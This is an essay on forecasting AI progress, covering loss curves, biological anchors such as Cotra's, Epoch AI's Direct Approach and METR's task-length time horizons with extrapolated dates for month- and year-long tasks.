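If a sum takes ten steps and counts as correct only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one sum in a thousand. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35% and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden leap in the share of sums solved. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that many apparent leaps in language models' performance smoothed out when answers received partial credit. The leap can still matter in practice, because an employer who needs all ten steps done correctly has no use for a partly correct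 answer.

Loss is also an average over every token, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose success at mathematical proof depends on one token in 10,000, and the probability a model assigns to the correct token there rises from 1% to 99%. The model has gone from hopeless to excellent at proofs, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005, which nobody would notice on a graph.

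The model with the lower loss can even be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing models by perplexity can favour confidence over correctness. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a 51% probability every time, so it always picks correctly, but its loss is 0.67. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, yet its loss is only 0.10.

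Forecasters have had some success extrapolating benchmark scores. In *Extrapolating GPT-N Performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) plotted the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 study against their loss and extended the curves. GPT-3's scores were roughly what the smaller models' scores implied. Finnveden judged that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more training compute than GPT-3 used, and thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough if developers only scaled up.

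In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones across a tenfold gap in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a large group of tasks, but 18 for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because unexpectedly large gains on some tasks offset unexpectedly small gains on others. Human-level AI is therefore harder to forecast when its definition requires success in *every* occupation, since that depends on the individual tasks. Timelines also usually extrapolate over several tenfold increases in compute, where the errors are presumably larger.

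Developers have found ways to improve models while barely changing their loss. Models are first trained on text, a stage now called pretraining. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The loss that developers report covers only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on this index, so the 22-point difference equals about 1.3 years of progress.

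Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. Between two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. That is 52% of the pace at which the best open models were improving overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of their progress wouldn't have appeared on a loss curve. The leading companies' closed models may differ.

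### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their own loss curves, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to hold back at each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

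The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining, each was tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. According to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR has since put the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

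Extending the old trend line would have badly underestimated how fast loss fell. On the new line, loss fell by roughly 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026. At the old rate, the same drop would have taken until about the middle of 2031.

One possible explanation is that the break comes from the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also raises a concern about tokens. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, there are fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Because GPT-4o came out in 2024, an uncorrected change of this kind could help explain why the early line is so flat, but not why loss fell in 2026.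 Another possible explanation is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results count against this, because they hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead.

A second possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. Its pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during the last two of those years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, known internally as Spud, in similar terms. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it is correct.

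The flat stretch may partly reflect a preference for models that were cheap to run. The larger GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 a year later, so OpenAI could already reach that level by building a big enough model.

The third reading is that pretraining research really has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Better training data may be part of the reason. Patel and Han (2026) found in small experiments that data had contributed more than model design to efficiency gains since 2019 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*). Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of new training methods, possibly as early as 2027, but that forecast doesn't show that research has already sped up.

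Anthropic's record helps distinguish between the last two readings. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. If catching up explains most of OpenAI's break, a company that never stalled should show a smaller one, and Anthropic does. But Anthropic shouldn't show any break unless something else was also speeding up. The most likely explanation is therefore a real but moderate acceleration, which looks much bigger at OpenAI because of its earlier stall. The two companies used different test data, so their slopes can't be compared directly.

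### What the break means for an extrapolation

The break doesn't refute scaling laws, because OpenAI's graph plots against date rather than compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's new models beat the old scaling curve or just moved along it faster. The formula does rule out a steady trend in its inputs as the cause of the break. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, loss would fall by a bit less each year, as in the worked example. For loss to start falling several times faster, growth in effective compute must have jumped or been unusually slow before.

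A forecast depends a lot on which slope it extends. If OpenAI was only catching up, the average over the whole record is a better guide than either line. Loss fell by about 0.19 from late 2022 to late 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year, which is roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. If research has sped up, that average is too low. Nine months of data can't settle this, but another year of models probably would, because the faster rate wouldn't last if OpenAI was only catching up.

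Abilities did not speed up when the improvement in loss did. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or an index of its own. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability comes from this and how much from pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. A forecaster who tracks only loss or only the index can therefore miss a change in the other.

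This makes any fixed target unreliable in the argument based on extrapolating neural networks to a human scale. Suppose a forecaster had worked out in early 2025 what pretraining loss a model would need to do some job. If Ivanov's estimate holds for that job, a model could have done it with a higher loss by mid-2026, and the forecast date would have been too late even if loss had stayed exactly on trend.

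## Estimating the scale at which a network matches a human

Target losses and test scores go out of date as methods improve, so a forecaster might look for a target outside AI. Many have turned to biology, estimating how much a person sees in childhood, how many connections a brain has, or how fast it computes. They assume that a network of the same scale would have roughly the same abilities. Forecasters call the biological quantity an anchor.

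### Turchin's extrapolations

In 2018 Turchin extended trends in data, network size and hardware to a human scale. For data, he defined a "human dataset" as everything a child sees in 12 years, or about 100,000 hours of video. (That is every hour of the 12 years, including sleep.) At 30 frames a second, it comes to

100,000 × 3,600 × 30 ≈ 10 billion images.

He started from the image collection that Sun and colleagues had used, which he put at 375 million images. Reaching 10 billion would take a 27-fold increase, or slightly under five doublings. He calculated that image collections were doubling every eight months, so five doublings would take 40 months, and he expected a human-sized dataset in 2021–22.

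The date was about right. In September 2022 Google researchers announced WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images with accompanying text, but it did not bring human-level vision. Turchin had also extended Sun and colleagues' logarithmic line, which reached nearly perfect performance at 100 billion images. However, when Google researchers trained models on that many images in 2025, scores on many standard tests levelled off.

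Turchin estimated network size by counting each parameter as roughly one synapse, a connection between two neurons. The brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses. Google had built a network with a billion parameters in 2012 and one with 130 billion in 2016. He described this as hundredfold growth in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, growing from 130 billion to 100 trillion parameters takes about seven years, and he estimated that networks would reach that size in 2024.

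Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, conceded that some of his earliest predictions, for 2021–22, had clearly failed, but he kept 2024 as his estimate for when networks would reach human scale. Language models were growing about tenfold a year, which would take them from 530 billion parameters in late 2021 to 100 trillion by 2024. Image networks had grown only 50- to 250-fold in eight years, and that trend pointed to the mid-2030s instead.

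None of the best models of 2024 came near 100 trillion parameters. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a forum essay from 2026, quotes an estimate of one to two trillion for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. That estimate is an AI model's guess based on GPT-5's price and speed, but even if it is several times too low, the prediction failed badly. The trend had come from developers making models too large for their training data, which they stopped doing after Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2022.

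Turchin took 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a cautious threshold for human-level performance. In 2018, five of Nvidia's DGX-2 computers supplied that for about $2 million, and the Summit supercomputer could reach 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. He concluded that large companies now had enough hardware for human-level AI and were limited by algorithms instead.

Turchin was right about the hardware, but a computing rate doesn't specify how long the machine has to run. A computer doing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. By this estimate, hardware as powerful as a brain would take a year to train GPT-3, which was far from human-level. Turchin did warn that such a machine would still need an extensive education.

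He also suggested that the hardest part of AI might be nearly over, because image recognition was already good and perception seems to need more computation than abstract reasoning (Moravec's paradox). Reasoning did come quickly, and by 2026 AI was helping to prove famous conjectures. But vision was further from solved than he thought, and visual errors made up most of the models' mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' exam.

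### How much computing a brain does

Turchin's 10¹⁶ figure is the bottom of the range for the median estimate in a 2015 review by Grace, so it isn't really a lower bound. The published estimates in that review ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and the median was somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷, with high uncertainty. The lowest estimate is over 300 times smaller than Turchin's figure.

Estimates differ this much mainly because people disagree about what to count. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses that each pass on one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's estimate from the retina. If each synapse instead passes on ten signals a second and each signal takes ten operations to imitate, the answer is 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's figure. If a machine must also reproduce the chemistry inside each cell, the number is vastly larger. Nobody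 knows how much of this detail matters for thinking.

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the whole range corresponds to a difference of about 11 or 12 years in the forecast.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to account for both this uncertainty and the missing training time. The report estimates how much compute it would take to train one transformative AI model using the methods of 2020. Cotra defined transformative AI more precisely in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

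Cotra gave six answers, each with its own probability distribution, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the medians and weights.

| Anchor | What training compute should match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 35% together with long-horizon |
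| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 35% together with short-horizon |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

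The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

**Lifetime.** Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate, performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by that age. Her median is ten thousand times higher, for two reasons. Things that engineers build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, plainly couldn't transform the economy, but a much lower median would have implied a good chance that a system of its scale could.

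**Evolution.** Cotra treated evolution as a single search that eventually found the human brain. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that on average each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over half a billion years (1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds), a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 6,000 FLOP/s per animal.

**Genome.** Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. A network with 750 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The genome anchor still implies a lot of compute because it assumes that training works like evolution, where an animal has to live for years before it is clear whether a change to its genes was an improvement.

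**Neural networks.** For the remaining anchors, Cotra started from the brain's speed and estimated how large a current network running at that speed would be, then how much data it would need. She measured data in "subjective seconds", each being the amount a person takes in during one second, which for reading is three or four words.

The hard part is what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, this is about one subjective second. For running a company it might be months. Training compute is then

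FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length.

Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and needs 20 trillion data points. Training takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second, 2 × 10³² with a horizon of 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), and 2 × 10³⁵ with a horizon of a million seconds (12 days). Cotra considered horizons of up to a billion seconds, and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

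Adding up the weights, starting from the anchor that needs the least compute, gives 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, at around 10³⁴ FLOP, or about thirty billion times what GPT-3 took. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much compute. The estimate assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years before levelling off, and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

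Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still thought it useful for setting limits, as the title of Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests. On this view, AI probably needs more compute than one childhood and less than all of evolution. The upper limit is less certain than it looks, because the 10⁴¹ figure counts only the animals' nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, points out that repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating the world the animals lived in.

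### What the forecast got wrong

A median of about 2050 now looks much too late, but the anchors don't seem to be the main reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast of 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute with the measured rate of 10.7-fold.

This is enough to explain most of the error. The medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is eleven factors of ten above GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in about 20 years, in 2040. (Cotra's date was later still because she expected growth to slow.) Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in under 11 years, in 2031. Alexander reports that John Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting measured growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model.

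Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task the way they can for a benchmark. The measured rate of progress for frontier AI is about threefold a year, which halves the compute needed every seven or eight months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

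In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35% (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra, 2022). The most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. She had previously imagined a model that could do almost any remote job, especially in science. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist on their own, AI that made the field ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

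Lowering the bar for a transformative model also shortened the horizon Cotra thought it might need. She had thought that such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would take long tasks with slow feedback. An AI that mostly writes and tests code could manage without this ability. She therefore gave significant weight to scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one subjective second instead of the 32 seconds typical of her short-horizon anchor. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated.

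One revision went the other way, and it exposes a weakness in the method. Cotra had fixed the size of the model from the brain and then used scaling laws to work out how much data it needed. Hoffmann and colleagues' results implied that a model of a given size should get more data than she had assumed, so her compute estimate went up. A commenter on the update found this very odd, because researchers had discovered how to reach any given loss with less compute, yet the forecast date for human-level AI moved later. I think most readers would agree with the commenter, unless the brain's size is a firm requirement. Another commenter suggested why it may not be. An animal can't easily double its lifespan to get more data, so evolution may have built brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get.

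### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI developed the Direct Approach, which estimates how much compute a model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from an expert's over a long passage. The estimate doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because a model that could write real ones cheaply would probably transform the economy.

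The calculation uses the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which *L* is a model's loss and *E* that of a perfect predictor. On each token of human writing, the gap *L* − *E* is the average evidence that an ideal judge gets that a person wrote it and the model didn't. To be confident at odds of 100 to 1, the judge has to collect ln 100, or about 4.6, units of evidence. Real judges are slower than ideal ones by some factor *s*. The number of tokens a person needs to read is therefore

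*K* = 4.6 × *s* / (*L* − *E*).

Epoch AI polled its own staff on the value of *s*, and the median answer was 53. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. With *s* at 53, *L* − *E* has to fall to about 0.044 for a model's writing to pass as human over that length. Under the loss formula's original constants, the model that reaches this with the least compute has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 1,300 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

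This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the judge has to read twice as much before telling the network from a human, the required compute rises about 90-fold. Epoch AI's range for *K* was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and at the geometric mean, about 21,000, the requirement is 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch staff's central guesses for *s* ranged from about 10 to 290, a spread that changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Using the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* cuts the figure for a typical paper from 4 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation also calls for about 400 times as much text as is publicly available, based on a 2022 estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens.

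Epoch AI called its result a soft upper bound, since developers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating people's writing. It therefore moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, so that a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Combining the adjusted estimates with trends in spending, chips and algorithms gave a median date of 2029 and a 10% chance by 2025. Epoch AI said these dates weren't its overall view.

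The bound could also fail in the other direction. A judge might fail to tell a model's paper from a scientist's only because they haven't repeated the experiments. A paper that merely looks like science is much less valuable than real science, and it may take less compute to produce.

### Does matching scale give matching ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's method in 2021, arguing that brains and machines use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no guide to the other. For example, a person who takes a minute to multiply two long numbers uses about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while a computer needs only a few operations.

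According to Alexander's earlier account in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky offered a rough anchor of his own, with some embarrassment. He argued that Moravec had gone wrong by leaving out training, and that the computation needed for training should lie somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and that of childhood, in which a capable learner gets as much as it can from its experience. Cotra's median estimates for the two are thirteen orders of magnitude apart.

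Even the animal evidence that scale improves performance is mixed. Turchin pointed out that animals with more neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to perform better. But in his figures, one whale has 37 billion cortical neurons and a human has 21 billion.

Recent AI training runs are a better test of the lifetime anchor. The largest runs of 2025 used about a hundred times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, matching those runs with 2020 methods would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The economy would take time to respond, but it isn't doubling every two and a half years, so for now the anchor looks too low. Yet models that probably have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses can do mathematics that almost no human can. So a network can match people at some tasks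 well before it reaches the brain's scale, and still fall short at others after passing it.

Alexander partly defends the anchors. He argues that the extreme ones cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain with a medium horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this is no reason for confidence. Rough guesses work when each is only slightly off. If you multiply five numbers that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. But averaging doesn't help if the method of making guesses is itself unreliable, and the essay takes counting the computations of worms as a sign that it was. The point about averaging seems right, but it leaves open whether the medium-horizon anchor was a good estimate or a lucky one. Alexander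 admits that he can't tell either.

They also disagree about whether AI has had the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky expected to make such calculations obsolete. The essay says it has. GPT-5 used perhaps 2.5 times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times its predecessor's, and much of the improvement came from letting models reason at length before answering. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many factors of ten in training compute. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's model. He is probably right about the date of human-level AI, since even a hundredfold saving in compute would bring it forward only two years at recent growth rates. But the change supports Yudkowsky on whether scale determines ability.

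Yudkowsky was also right that 2050 was too late. He expected new methods to bring the date forward, but instead the existing ones improved faster than Cotra had assumed. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that mistaken long timelines, with Cotra's as the prime example, controlled how Open Philanthropy and its allies spent their money.

### What forecasters still use

Forecasters still calculate effective compute from spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, then ask when it will pass some threshold, but they mostly no longer get that threshold from biology. According to the 2026 essay, Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. The Direct Approach is now used mainly to think about upper limits, because its inputs are too uncertain to give a date.

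Cotra's idea of a horizon is also still used, though often to mean something else. Cotra's horizon is how much data it takes in training to tell whether a change has helped, while METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete. Alexander says that METR's measurements rule out the shortest horizons, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and human-level AI evidently needs more than that. But a model can learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, and they have gone from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor and Cotra's 2022 revision towards it.

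Task length has a major advantage over every anchor in this debate because researchers can measure it in existing models. The AI Futures Project now uses it to set its threshold. Alexander reports the project's guess that AI will begin to improve itself in earnest once it can handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months.

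## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR pays people to do the same tasks it gives AI models in order to measure how long the tasks take a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself works on them.

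### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a file of commands. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by up to 30 times, takes about 8 hours.

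METR timed professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

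*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any value of β.

A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. These numbers are close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in March 2025. Across the models in the study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

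### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. In between, the horizons of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the horizon of the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper.

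*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend from one hour in March 2025 would have given only about 7 hours by then. But the new doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two recent estimates from January, so the faster pace that began around 2024 seems to have continued through 2026 without speeding up again.

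One forecast for 2026 did rather well. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that 24 was probably much too low. The measured 27 hours is close to the original guess, though METR's new tasks are harder than the ones Cotra was forecasting.

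### From 27 hours to a month and a year

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is

doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon).

Going from 27 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. Going from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour working year is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. The table also includes an 80% success rate, assuming that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and so two doublings behind.

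| Task length | Success rate | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.6 | 9–10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A month (167 hours) | 80% | 4.6 | 17 months (spring 2028) | 32 months (mid-2029) |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 80% | 8.2 | 30 months (spring 2029) | 57 months (autumn 2031) |

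The doubling time matters much more than the starting point. If METR's 27-hour estimate is double the true value, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time (3.6 or 7 months). But if the true doubling time is twice as long as assumed, the wait until each date doubles. Forecasting models that take horizons as inputs are also more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting point.

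Kwa and colleagues expected a month-long horizon in about mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster pace of 2024–25 continued. They said the pace might slow, because training models to act as agents may have been a one-time gain and developers may not be able to keep increasing compute as fast as they have. They also said that AI that does research could shorten the doubling time. I don't think we can tell from the record so far which of these will matter most, so the seven-month column is a serious possibility even though the recent data fit the other one better.

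### Epoch's index and whether progress has sped up

The horizons come from one set of tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks instead, using a method from exam design called item response theory. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index built from mathematics questions:

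chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose *a* is 1 throughout. Model A gets 50% on an easy test and model B gets 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a harder test, B gets 50% and C gets 88%, so C is two units above B and four above A. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. (Anthropic has an internal version of the index, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

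Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of ability: its main index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite time, to the models released up to a given date and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Then it moved the date forward and repeated the test.

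Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily steepening curves did nearly as well, which is a problem for forecasters because curves that match for six months can be far apart after three years.

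A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, showing no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

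In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can establish acceleration from such data. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but its points aren't equal steps in ability the way degrees are equal steps in temperature. Stretching the top of the scale makes steady progress look like acceleration.

Time horizons have natural units, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a version of the same problem in them. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

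The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so a trend line that starts in those years exaggerates how fast they were improving. The easy stretch can't explain the growth in 2026, when the best models were already far past 30 minutes. A forecast of month-long tasks assumes that the trend will continue on METR's scale, not that equal steps on that scale are equal steps in ability. No choice of scale can guarantee that the trend will continue.

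### Tidy tasks and real work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways METR's original tasks differ from most jobs. A program can score every task. The AI doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, rarely has to conserve resources, and can usually recover from a mistake. Its environment also changes little while it works.

To see how much this matters, METR scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been the headline result, since no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. But those models are now very old, and they had been improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which matters more for an extrapolation.

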